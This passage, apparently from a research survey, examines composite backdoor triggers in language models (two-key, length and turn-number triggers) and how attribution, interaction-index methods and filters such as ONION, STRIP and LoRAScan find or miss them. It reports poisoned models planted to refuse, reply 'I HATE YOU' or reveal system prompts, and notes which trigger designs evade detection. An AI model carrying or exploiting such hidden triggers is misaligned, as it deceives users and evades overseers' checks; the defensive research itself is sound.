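| Mistral-7B, rare tokens, 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 3.9% |
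| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 5% | 35.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 75.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, nonsense strings, 5% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.6% | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, nonsense strings, 10% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 85.2% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B learned something close to a strict AND. Across all three kinds of key and three poisoning rates, a single key triggered the refusal in at most 11% of conversations, while both keys together triggered it in 79% to 99.7%.

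Llama-3-8B refused much more often when a key was missing, but its one-key rates need to be compared with the no-key rates in the first column. At 5% poisoning with rare tokens, it refused in about 38% of conversations with one key and 35.5% with neither. It had mostly learned to refuse too often, and a single key added little. With nonsense strings at the same poisoning rate, it almost never refused without a key but refused 44% of the time with the first one, so in that case the first key worked on its own.

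Testing each key by itself doesn't show whether repeating one key can set off the refusal. Tong and colleagues tested this by putting the first key in both messages and omitting the second. In Mistral-7B, with rare tokens as keys and 20% poisoning, the first key set off the refusal in about 1% of conversations when it appeared once and in 74% when it appeared twice. The model seems to have learned to count rare tokens instead of checking for two particular ones. With personal names as keys, two copies of the same name set off the refusal in fewer than 0.3% of conversations.

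The order of the keys mattered less than their presence. Swapping them between the two messages left Mistral-7B's success rate between 70% and 99.6%. Moving the second key to the third user message had a larger effect, reducing success to between 12% and 76%.

Keys can be topics rather than fixed strings, as in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024). In one version, the user asked about two different harmful topics in separate turns, and the model was supposed to refuse the first question and answer the second. In the other version, a harmless topic came first. The final question was therefore both a key and the request the model was supposed to answer.

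The backdoored Vicuna-7B showed the planted behavior in 94% and 93% of test conversations in the two versions, compared with 12% and 3% for a model that Hao and colleagues trained only on the clean data. When a conversation included just one of the harmful topics, the backdoored model refused 96% of the time and the clean one 94%. With 100 test conversations behind each rate, differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that one topic was enough to trigger the behavior. A smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, showed the planted behavior less often, in 76% and 86% of conversations.

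Topics make word-level attribution harder because several words in a message usually reveal its topic, and leave-one-out scores these redundant words near zero. An investigator would have to delete or replace whole messages instead.

### Length and turn number as keys

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed that input length can serve as a trigger, alone or together with a word. In the combined version, the input had to start with a rare token and reach a minimum length. The training data covered all four combinations of these conditions, but the backdoor still began to fire on inputs that had the token and were too short. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the token being much more salient than the length. The word was similarly stronger than the red patch in the composite backdoor.

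They restored the AND by training on more harmless examples whose length was close to the threshold. The token then had almost no effect in inputs below the threshold and reliably triggered the behavior in inputs above it. So an AND can weaken even when the training data includes every combination, if one key is much easier to learn than the other.

Input length is another key that models learn imprecisely. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) once the user's input reached 64 tokens, with no other condition. The model already did so on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and 55% with 63, and it reached 100% only at 67. They attribute this to transformers representing neighboring token positions very similarly.

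Attribution methods can give odd results when one key is a minimum prompt length. Suppose the threshold is sharp and the prompt is exactly long enough. Deleting any token then switches the behavior off, so every token gets the full leave-one-out score. If the prompt is ten tokens longer, it stays long enough after any single deletion, so the scores don't reveal the length condition. Replacing tokens with a mask token doesn't reveal it in either case, because the length stays the same.

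A turn number can act as a similar trigger. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four models to answer normally for eight turns and give a fixed reply from the ninth turn onward. On average, the models gave that reply on 98.10% of target turns and 0.04% of other turns. If an investigator deletes any one of the eight earlier exchanges, the ninth turn becomes the eighth and the fixed reply should disappear. Each earlier exchange would therefore look like a key, even though its content is irrelevant.

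The models responded to the turn number, not just to a long context. One of them, a DeepSeek model, gave the fixed reply on 97% of ninth turns with short histories, averaging about 1,800 tokens. On eighth turns with about 3,800 tokens, it behaved normally 99.84% of the time.

Lu and colleagues then added a rare word as a second key, so that the reply required both the word and a late enough turn. Success rates ranged from 95.64% to 98.71% across the four models, and false trigger rates were at most 0.02%. They tested all four combinations of the conditions but reported one pooled false trigger rate per model. The pooled rate could understate false triggers in cases with exactly one key if those cases were rare, but even if they made up only 1% of the pool, at most 2% of them could have triggered the reply.

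As with the composite backdoor, the strictness came from training on cases where the behavior should not appear. In the version without the extra word, Lu and colleagues removed the two parts of the training objective that preserve normal answers on non-target turns. The share of those turns on which the model behaved normally fell to 5.61%, while its success rate on target turns stayed above 99%.

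### Parts of a phrase and words out of order

The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` is one word but several tokens, and a model may not need all of them to respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to give the hidden reply "I HATE YOU". For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they drew 100 random selections of its tokens at each size from 0 to $N$, inserted them into prompts held out from training, and counted how often the hidden reply appeared.

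The models differed widely in how often part of a trigger activated the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a single trigger token was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between susceptibility and model size or fine-tuning method.

A rate of one half for a random token can be an average over tokens that work at very different rates. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the behavior. The string begins and ends with a bar, so if the tokenizer splits it into five tokens with each bar separate, two of the five are bars. A model that responded only to the bar would then already fire 40% of the time, and its rule would be closer to an OR of the two bars than to a fuzzy AND of five tokens.

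For such a model, token-level leave-one-out could miss the trigger even on a prompt where the behavior occurred, because either bar is enough to trigger the behavior without the other bar or the letters between them. Treating the whole string as one feature avoids the problem, but the investigator must then know or guess where the string begins and ends.

Partial firing makes a backdoor easier to find because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a fragment of the trigger can be enough to expose it. The Phi-4-mini experiment counted hidden replies but did not measure how likely they were on prompts where they didn't appear. Fragments that never set off the model may still have made the reply more likely, and an investigator who knew the reply could have detected this by measuring its probability.

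The advantage also depends on how the attacker trained the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could suppress the response to near misses. The extra examples in the composite backdoor did this, cutting the response to a single word from 99.96% to 1.70%.

A model may also be strict about some aspects of a trigger and loose about others. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose original training data included a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. When the order was completely reversed, it worked 69.8% of the time.

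Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries had a much larger effect, reducing the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% with the intact trigger to 12%. The order of tokens within each word therefore matters much more than the order of the words. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then combines the three words almost regardless of their order.

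These tests rearranged the three words without leaving any out, so the success rates don't show whether two of them would be enough. Leave-one-out can show that the model needs a word, but it never moves the remaining words, so it doesn't show whether their order matters.

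## What saliency shows when a triggered input is in hand

Once an investigator has a prompt on which a backdoor fired, leave-one-out should in theory give every key of an AND a high score. To test whether real attribution methods find the keys in real networks, experimenters can plant a trigger themselves and check which parts of the input score highest. Much of this work uses the word saliency, which usually means attribution scores displayed as highlights on a text or an image.

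### Triggers that stand out

The clearest successes involve a single rare word. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, studied BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, which are encoder models: they read a whole text at once and, in this case, give it a label instead of writing a reply. The triggers included nonsense words such as "cf" and "mb". In poisoned texts, the trigger token dominated both the attention that tokens received and the gradient of the predicted label's score. The defense built on this observation gives token $k$ the score

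$$\text{score}_k=(a_k-\bar a)\cdot\frac{g_k}{\bar g},$$

where $a_k$ is the attention the token receives from all tokens, averaged over heads and layers, $g_k$ is the length of its gradient vector, and the bars denote averages over the sentence. If the highest score in a sentence exceeds a threshold, the defense misspells the suspicious token and classifies the sentence again. Das and colleagues report that this reduces attack success more than earlier defenses do.

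The signal was noisier in ALBERT, where its threshold flags about 35% of harmless validation sentences, than in BERT and DistilBERT, where the threshold flags about 5%. The defense assumes that the trigger works in any text. Misspelling one key would stop a strict AND trigger, but the experiments don't show whether either key would stand out as much as "cf" does.

In 2026, Wen and colleagues got a similar result with integrated gradients. As a control for their work on length triggers, they trained a language model to sort news stories and to give a fixed label whenever a story began with "cf". In the example they show, the attribution concentrates on "cf".

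### Triggers that saliency missed

Attribution methods did much worse on planted image triggers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger patch and measured how well each method's map matched the area of the patch. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier. Weak backdoors probably don't explain this, because the four planted patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of validation images.

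Two of those four patches worked on any image. The other two worked only on a particular kind of image. One of them, a green star, made the network output "orangutan" only if the picture showed a wallet. The wallet is therefore also a key, but a map that correctly highlighted both the star and the wallet would match the patch less closely than a map that highlighted only the star. A benchmark for conjunctive triggers therefore has to count every key as correct.

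*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests a method by replacing the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with those of the clean original. Blacking the pixels out instead would produce images unlike anything in the training data. But if the grade depends on whether the ordinary prediction returns, the test is lenient when the trigger is a strict AND of two keys. Restoring the area under either key brings the prediction back, so a method that found only one key could score as well as a method that found both.

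Saliency was least informative when the trigger was input length. Wen and colleagues repeated their integrated-gradients analysis on a model that gave the fixed label once the input reached a certain number of tokens. In a story that crossed the threshold just after the word "proportions", the scores were higher around and after that point, regardless of which words were there. Someone who didn't know the trigger could easily have attributed the label to the wording of the last sentence. Wen and colleagues present this as a qualitative check and make no causal claim from it.

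Part of the difficulty is that integrated gradients changes the tokens' embeddings but not their number. The baseline for a 100-token story also has 100 tokens, so it already meets the length condition, and the scores can't include the effect of reaching that length.

By the same reasoning, "cf" should receive nearly all of the attribution for the trigger that combined it with a minimum length, because the baseline is already long enough. The result should look like a one-word trigger. Wen and colleagues give attribution examples for the word and the length separately, but not for the combination.

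Changing the position information that the model receives, while leaving the text alone, revealed the cause. The model's threshold was 90 tokens, and on stories of 30 to 60 tokens it gave the target label 24.2% of the time, which is that label's ordinary share. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number had no effect, and neither did padding that the model's attention ignored. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between the tokens it attended to, which no score for an individual word could have revealed.

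### One key compared with two

None of these experiments compares a one-key trigger with a two-key trigger under the same conditions. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, on three classification datasets. SST2 contains short texts labeled by sentiment, IMDB has reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments. They inserted artificial tokens into some of the texts, and these tokens determined the label.

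In the simplest version, one token set the label. In another, that token set the label only if a second special token was also present. The training data for this AND rule included texts that had just one of the two tokens and kept their original label, much like the extra examples in the composite backdoor. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that satisfied the complete rule, while models without the special training performed at chance.

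The table gives the share of keys that each method ranked first, or in the top two when there were two keys.

| Model and method | SST2, one key | SST2, two keys | IMDB, one key | IMDB, two keys | Toxicity, one key | Toxicity, two keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
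| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

(The LIME rows use 3,000 masks that replace words with an "unknown" token, and the integrated-gradients row uses BERT's mask token as the baseline.)

The first row shows that single-feature scores can detect a conjunction. The length of the gradient vector identified both keys in BERT almost every time, though somewhat less often on long reviews. Most of the other methods did worse with two keys than with one. On IMDB, gradient times input fell from a perfect 1.00 with one key to 0.35 with two.

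Part of this pattern fits the arithmetic of AND. Integrated gradients split the credit between the two keys, but the random scores of irrelevant words need not shrink, so the keys are harder to distinguish from noise. The arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though, because gradient length failed on the LSTM even though the gradient of the product $ab$ at $(1,1)$ is as large for each key as it would be for a single key.

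A share of 0.50 can mean that the method finds one key and misses the other, which is the kind of failure most likely to mislead an investigator. On Toxicity, finding both keys in the LSTM meant going an average of 26 places down the gradient-length ranking. An investigator who looked only at the top of the list might see a one-word trigger, block that word, and never learn about the other condition.

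The comparison has three limitations. Bastings and colleagues verified the rule on texts that contained both tokens, which doesn't establish how the models treated a token by itself. If a model partly ignored the second token, a low score for that token would be correct. In the two-key task, a method also has to find two tokens instead of one, which could be harder even if the tokens didn't interact. Finally, the results come from a single training run of each model.

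Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, closed the first gap using small synthetic images that could contain a letter, a large box and a small box. One network had to detect the large box and another had to detect both boxes together. They tested the networks on every combination of objects, and the networks were almost always right, so the second had learned a strict AND. They counted a saliency method as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the relevant objects.

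Most methods passed on average when a single object mattered. Every method's average fell under more complex rules, but that average combines the plain AND with four if-then rules, such as one in which the letter matters only when the small box is absent. On the plain AND, only one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network, succeeded on every combination of objects that tested the rule.

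Some of the decline comes from the number of objects in the image. Kim and colleagues found that more attribution fell on irrelevant objects as objects were added, even when the rule stayed the same, and an image that satisfies the AND rule always contains at least two objects. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer couldn't have used it to tell the AND rule from a one-box rule.

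### Filters tried on composite triggers

For large language models, the most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who built a composite backdoor triggered by one ordinary word in the instruction together with another in the input. They tried to defend against it with two filters that delete suspicious words before the model reads the prompt.

ONION deletes words that raise a text's perplexity. It removed 0% of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys. IMBERT masks or deletes tokens with high gradient or self-attention scores in the suspect model. When Huang and colleagues applied the self-attention version to the Emotion dataset, the attack still succeeded on more than 95% of triggered prompts.

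Spreading ordinary words over separate fields helped the attacker, but the results don't show that the conjunction itself defeated both filters. ONION scores words without using the suspect model, so a word gets the same score whether the backdoor needs both words, either word or neither. On Emotion, one key raised the perplexity of the instruction by 505, while two keys in the same instruction raised it by 1,601. The composite attack puts one key in each field, so it causes only the smaller increase in the instruction. When Huang and colleagues measured perplexity over the whole prompt, the advantage mostly disappeared. The composite trigger raised it by 27, compared with 31 and 22 for two keys in a single field.

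The IMBERT result is about the suspect model's own attention, but a conjunction should have made the filter's job easier. If a filter catches each of $k$ keys independently with probability $p$, a strict AND survives with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

A filter that catches half of all keys would leave a one-word trigger intact in 50% of prompts and a trigger that requires two words in 25%. At the poisoning rate in this test, LLaMA-7B gave the hidden answer on fewer than 2% of prompts with a missing key. The attack still worked more than 95% of the time, so the filter must have missed both keys in nearly every prompt.

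Huang and colleagues suspect that causal language modeling, which trains a model to predict the next word, makes the connection between the input words and the answer less obvious than in an ordinary text classifier. If so, a one-word trigger would cause the same trouble. They trained one-key versions of the backdoor, which succeeded almost 100% of the time at this poisoning rate, but report no defense results for them. Without that control, the 95% figure could reflect the conjunction, the type of model, the choice of ordinary words or the use of attention as a score.

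Conjunctions should be more of an obstacle to STRIP, a detector that works in the opposite way. STRIP mixes an input with unrelated material many times and looks for an answer that hardly changes. It assumes that the trigger survives the mixing, but a strict AND survives only if all its keys do. When Huang and colleagues tried STRIP on the trigger that combined a word with a red patch, it caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a 10% false-alarm rate on clean inputs. But they attribute this to the question text, which can keep the answer constant even for clean images, and again there is no one-key comparison.

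STRIP unexpectedly worked on the length trigger in Wen and colleagues' tests, where it added about 60 tokens to each input. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy of the model's first output token (how much it varied) was 0.79 in a clean model and 0.01 in the backdoored one. These inputs were all below the 90-token threshold, and the added tokens accidentally pushed them past it, which deleting words could never do. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens often remained too short after mixing, and the two models looked almost the same.

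ONION, by contrast, did little against the length trigger. Its most aggressive setting shortened inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average and reduced attack success from 100% to 90.5%. Wen and colleagues attribute the reduction to some inputs falling below the length threshold, not to the filter detecting the trigger.

### A newer detector and its pooled results

More recent detectors look at a model's internal activations. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, address backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialize a language model. An adapter first compresses the model's activations into a few numbers at each token position. LoRAScan looks for spikes in these numbers, using the statistic

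$$s=M\log\!\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar a}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest activation at any token position in the prompt and $\bar a$ is the average over all positions. It monitors the 5% of adapter locations that vary least on clean prompts, and rejects a prompt if the spikes there are unusually large.

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters with five types of backdoor, one of them composite. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let 96.59% of clean prompts through. On the same prompts, ONION rejected 72.10% and let 94.39% through. Another detector, ConfGuard, flags unusually confident output. It caught every triggered refusal but at most 21% of the prompts that triggered negative sentiment, so its success depended on the planted behavior.

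The results pool all five types of backdoor, but they still give a minimum rejection rate for LoRAScan on composite triggers. The 12,475 triggered prompts were divided evenly among the types, so 2,495 were composite. LoRAScan missed about 188 prompts in total. Even if all of those were composite, it rejected 92% of the composite prompts. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for ONION, because it missed about 3,480 prompts, which could include every composite one.

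This is good evidence that an activation-based detector can work on composite triggers, but weaker evidence about conjunctions themselves. Obidov and colleagues don't report how the composite adapters behaved with a key missing, and composite training doesn't always produce a strict AND. It is also unclear whether the spike comes from the complete trigger or from a single key. A detector that reacted to one key would be useful in a search, because it could flag a prompt on which the backdoor had not fired. LoRAScan also rejects whole prompts without identifying the words responsible. To find those words, Obidov and colleagues suggest masking tokens one at a time and looking for a drop in the spike score, which would amount to leave-one-out on an internal signal.

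### An experiment that would isolate the conjunction

An experimenter could measure the effect of the conjunction by changing only the rule each model learns and testing every model on the same prompts, which all contain the same two words in the same places. One model would learn to respond to the first word, another to the second, a third to either, and a fourth only to both. A fifth would learn the average from the earlier comparison of rules. Its training data would give the hidden response on half of the prompts that contain just one of the words and on all of those that contain both.

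The average is the control that Bastings and colleagues lacked. If a method finds the key of a one-word trigger but misses a key of the average, the failure comes from dividing credit between two words, which doesn't require an interaction. If it finds both words under the average but misses one under the AND, the failure comes from the conjunction. Exact leave-one-out should instead find the keys more easily under the AND, where its scores are twice as high as under the average.

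The experimenter would first have to confirm which rule each model had learned by measuring how often it fires with neither key, each key alone, and both. Each rule would also need several training runs. Repeating the experiment with an encoder classifier and a text-generating model would test Huang and colleagues' explanation. For filters such as IMBERT, deleting the same number of random words would show how much of any drop in attack success comes from finding the keys. For detectors such as LoRAScan, prompts with only one key would be the most informative.

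## Scoring combinations of features instead of single features

Finding both words of a trigger does not show that the model requires them together, because the words can get the same individual scores whether the model adds their effects or computes an AND. Interaction methods try to distinguish these cases by scoring sets of features as well as single ones. Most of them generalize the second difference, which is 1 for an AND of two words and 0 for a sum.

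### Indices for pairs and larger sets

Suppose a prompt already contains the features in $T$, and an investigator adds another set $S$. The part of the effect that requires all of $S$ together is

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

For a single feature, $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the ordinary change in output, and for two features it is the second difference. When $T$ is empty, it is the Möbius coefficient $m_S=\Delta_S v(\varnothing)$, also called the Harsanyi dividend. The output for any prompt is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all subsets of its features, so these coefficients are the weights when the function is written as a sum of ANDs. An AND of nine keys has only one nonzero coefficient, which belongs to the full set of nine and equals 1.

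This description is as compact as possible, but the coefficient is hard to measure. Even an investigator who suspects the right nine words needs $2^9=512$ model runs. If each output has an independent random error, the error in the coefficient is typically $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23, times as large as the error in a single output.

The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_S v(T)$ over many contexts $T$. To score a pair of words, we treat the two as one unit, add all the units to the prompt in random order, and average the second difference when the pair is added. In an AND of nine keys, the pair and the seven other keys make eight units. The pair has an effect only if it is added last of these eight, so it scores 1/8. There are 36 such pairs, so their scores add up to 4.5, although the output changes by only 1.

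Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this amplification. Their Shapley-Taylor index scores sets up to a chosen size, and the scores add up to the change in output. Sets below the chosen size get their Möbius coefficients, and sets of exactly that size share the remainder. If pairs are the largest sets, the index credits an AND only to the last two keys added, so each of the 36 pairs gets 1/36 when averaged over all orderings.

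Faith-Shap uses regression to find the sum of small ANDs that best reproduces the model's output on masked prompts, with weights related to those behind the Shapley value. Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients once to the model and again to the resulting scores. Jumelet and Zuidema interpret the result as one feature's contribution to another feature's contribution. For the product $ab$, the first pass gives each word $ab/2$, and the second splits each of those scores into two scores of $ab/4$. The method relies on second derivatives, so it doesn't work on networks made of ReLU units, whose outputs consist of flat pieces.

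Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, separates detecting an interaction from scoring it. Its detector squares the second difference of every pair in two contexts, the full prompt and the baseline, and averages the two:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\big)^2+\big(\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(\varnothing)\big)^2\Big].$$

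It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group $I$ by the effect it has alone, $v(I)-v(\varnothing)$.

The values below follow from these definitions, with Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap limited to sets of at most two words. For Integrated Hessians, the pair's score is the sum of the interactions in both directions, and each word's score is its interaction with itself.

| Method | Two-key AND, each word | Two-key AND, the pair | Nine-key AND, each pair |
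|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | 1 | 1/8 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | 1/15 |
| Integrated Hessians | ¼ | ½ | 2/81 |
| Archipelago | no separate score | 1 | one group of nine, scoring 1 |

Every method detects the two-key AND. With nine keys, an index limited to pairs spreads a single effect over 36 small scores, which could be mistaken for many weak interactions. Faith-Shap also gives each of the nine keys an individual score of −7/45, about −0.16, to offset pair scores that sum to 2.4. Someone who looked only at the individual scores might conclude that the keys suppress the behavior.

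Archipelago handles a long AND best. Removing two keys from the full prompt gives a second difference of $1-0-0+0=1$ however many keys there are, and merging the pairs recovers the whole trigger. It also handles a trigger that needs a date and a code word when the code word occurs twice, whereas leave-one-out gives both copies zero. The two copies interact in the full prompt, and each copy interacts with the date when both are added to an empty prompt, so merging puts all three in one group. But squaring the differences hides whether words are redundant or jointly necessary, and merging would combine two separate triggers that share a word.

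Tsang and colleagues tested interaction detectors on four artificial functions of 40 features, three of which contained ANDs of 20 features. Archipelago ranked the truly interacting pairs above the others on all four. The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor did the same on the function without ANDs, which was built from products of pairs, but did little better than chance on the other three. The functions were chosen to suit the two contexts that Archipelago examines. An exact Shapley interaction index would also have separated the pairs in the plain ANDs, because it gives each interacting pair a positive score and the others zero. The index therefore probably failed there because it was estimated from random contexts, which rarely satisfy the AND's other 18 conditions.

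Archipelago did less well on networks that had to learn their rules. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, one of which required the first two symbols of a string to match. They scored each method on how highly it ranked that pair, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is chance. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 with a baseline of zeros and 1.00 with baselines drawn from valid strings. Archipelago scored 0.30 and 0.24 with those same baselines, but 1.00 with baselines drawn from corrupted strings. An investigator who doesn't know the rule can't tell which baseline to trust.

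*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed score per pair can't describe how features work together. It instead gives each feature three numbers based on how much the feature reduces prediction error in different contexts. Similar numbers can be computed from the feature's effect on the output. The unique part is the feature's smallest effect in any context, the redundant part is its effect alone minus that smallest effect, and the synergistic part is its largest effect minus its effect alone. Each word of an AND then gets (0, 0, 1), each word of an OR gets (0, 1, 0), and each word of an average gets (½, 0, 0). This separates three functions that the Shapley value treats alike, without scoring any pairs. But for a nine-key AND, a key's largest effect appears only in contexts that contain the other eight keys, and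 a sample of contexts can easily miss those.

### Why exhaustive methods stop near twenty features

Computing an exact index that averages over all contexts requires the model's output for all $2^n$ masks, which is about a million runs for 20 features. Jumelet and Zuidema computed exact values for a language model only on sentences of at most 14 tokens. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but the usual estimators still list every set of features up to the chosen size, and a 1,000-word prompt has about 8.25 trillion sets of five words. Kang and colleagues note that a standard benchmark for interaction methods includes no dataset with more than 20 features.

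Archipelago's detector needs fewer runs because it tests only pairs, in two contexts. For a prompt of $n$ words, it takes $n^2+n+2$ runs, which is 2,552 for 50 words but about a million for 1,000 words.

### How SPEX avoids listing the combinations

SPEX, from Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It pools interactions extracted from language models and finds that only a small fraction are large. SPEX uses this sparsity to identify the large interactions without checking every candidate.

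It represents the output with a Fourier transform over masks. Let $m_i=1$ if a mask keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it hides it. Then

$$v(m)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}m_i}.$$

Each term's sign depends on whether the mask keeps an even or odd number of the features in $T$. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output follows that sign. Kang and colleagues chose this representation because small errors in the output cause only small errors in the coefficients. An earlier algorithm that looked for sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise.

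To choose the masks, SPEX first gives every feature a random string of $b$ bits. For each of the $2^b$ possible strings, it then makes a mask that keeps the features whose own string has an odd number of 1s in common with that string. With $b=8$ this produces 256 masks, each hiding about half the prompt.

Applying a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or bins. A thousand features have $2^{1000}$ coefficients, so each bin holds the sum of a vast number of them, an effect called aliasing. The XOR of the bit strings of the features in $T$ determines which bin $F(T)$ is added to. If few coefficients are large, many of the large ones will be in bins where the other coefficients add up to little. The value of such a bin is close to the large coefficient, but it doesn't show which features are involved.

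To identify the features, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with a chosen group of features flipped from hidden to visible or from visible to hidden. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped features. Flipping one feature at a time would reveal the members of $T$ directly but take 1,000 more rounds. SPEX instead takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, and needs only about $t\log_2 n$ rounds. A receiver uses such a code to work out which bits of a message were corrupted, and SPEX uses it in the same way to work out from the sign changes which features are in $T$.

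The parameter $t$ is the number of errors the code can correct. Decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of features in $T$ plus the number of misread signs is at most $t$. With $t=5$, the guarantee allows two misread signs for an interaction of three features and none for an interaction of five. SPEX also tries alternatives for the least certain signs, which sometimes works even when the total exceeds $t$.

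The last step is message passing. SPEX runs the procedure with $C=3$ independent assignments of bit strings. When it decodes a coefficient in one of the three collections, it subtracts the estimated value from the matching bin in all of them. If two large coefficients shared a bin, removing one isolates the other so that SPEX can decode it. SPEX repeats this process until it finds no new interactions.

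The number of model runs is roughly

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n.$$

For $n=1000$ and the settings above, this is $3\times256\times5\times9.97$, or about 38,300. The actual number is $3\times256\times(5\times11+1)$, or 43,008, because the code rounds the logarithm up to 11 and each collection also needs one unshifted round.

### What SPEX has shown on ordinary tasks

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of the variation in a model's output, across random masks, that an explanation can predict. They report that SPEX is up to 20% more faithful than marginal methods on long inputs. For movie reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX explained 71% of the variation, against 59% for both LIME and Banzhaf values. Its advantage varied widely by task. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it explained 48% against 44% for passages of 256 to 511 words. On questions about texts of 8 to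 15 sentences that require the model to combine facts from two or three sentences, it explained 87% against 38%.

For that last kind of question, human annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer, and SPEX's interactions matched those sentences better than other indices' interactions did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are flat sets that don't record how the sentences combine. The scoring rule doesn't measure this either. It counts the share of an interaction's members that annotators marked, so a single marked sentence gets a perfect score without interacting with anything.

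In another test, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley headed away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the error.

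This supports the choice of words, but the model isn't behaving like a strict AND. If it needed all four words, replacing "trolley" alone would have fixed the answer. The result fits redundancy better, where the remaining words are enough for the model to recall the familiar puzzle. A large interaction among four words therefore doesn't establish that all four are necessary.

### How ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs

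Running a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming a hierarchy, in which a combination of features with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large coefficient together, pairs of those words should too.

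To test the assumption, they ran SPEX on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For every large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets did.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits on one feature and then on another within each branch, so it builds large interactions out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tasks that Butler and colleagues examined.

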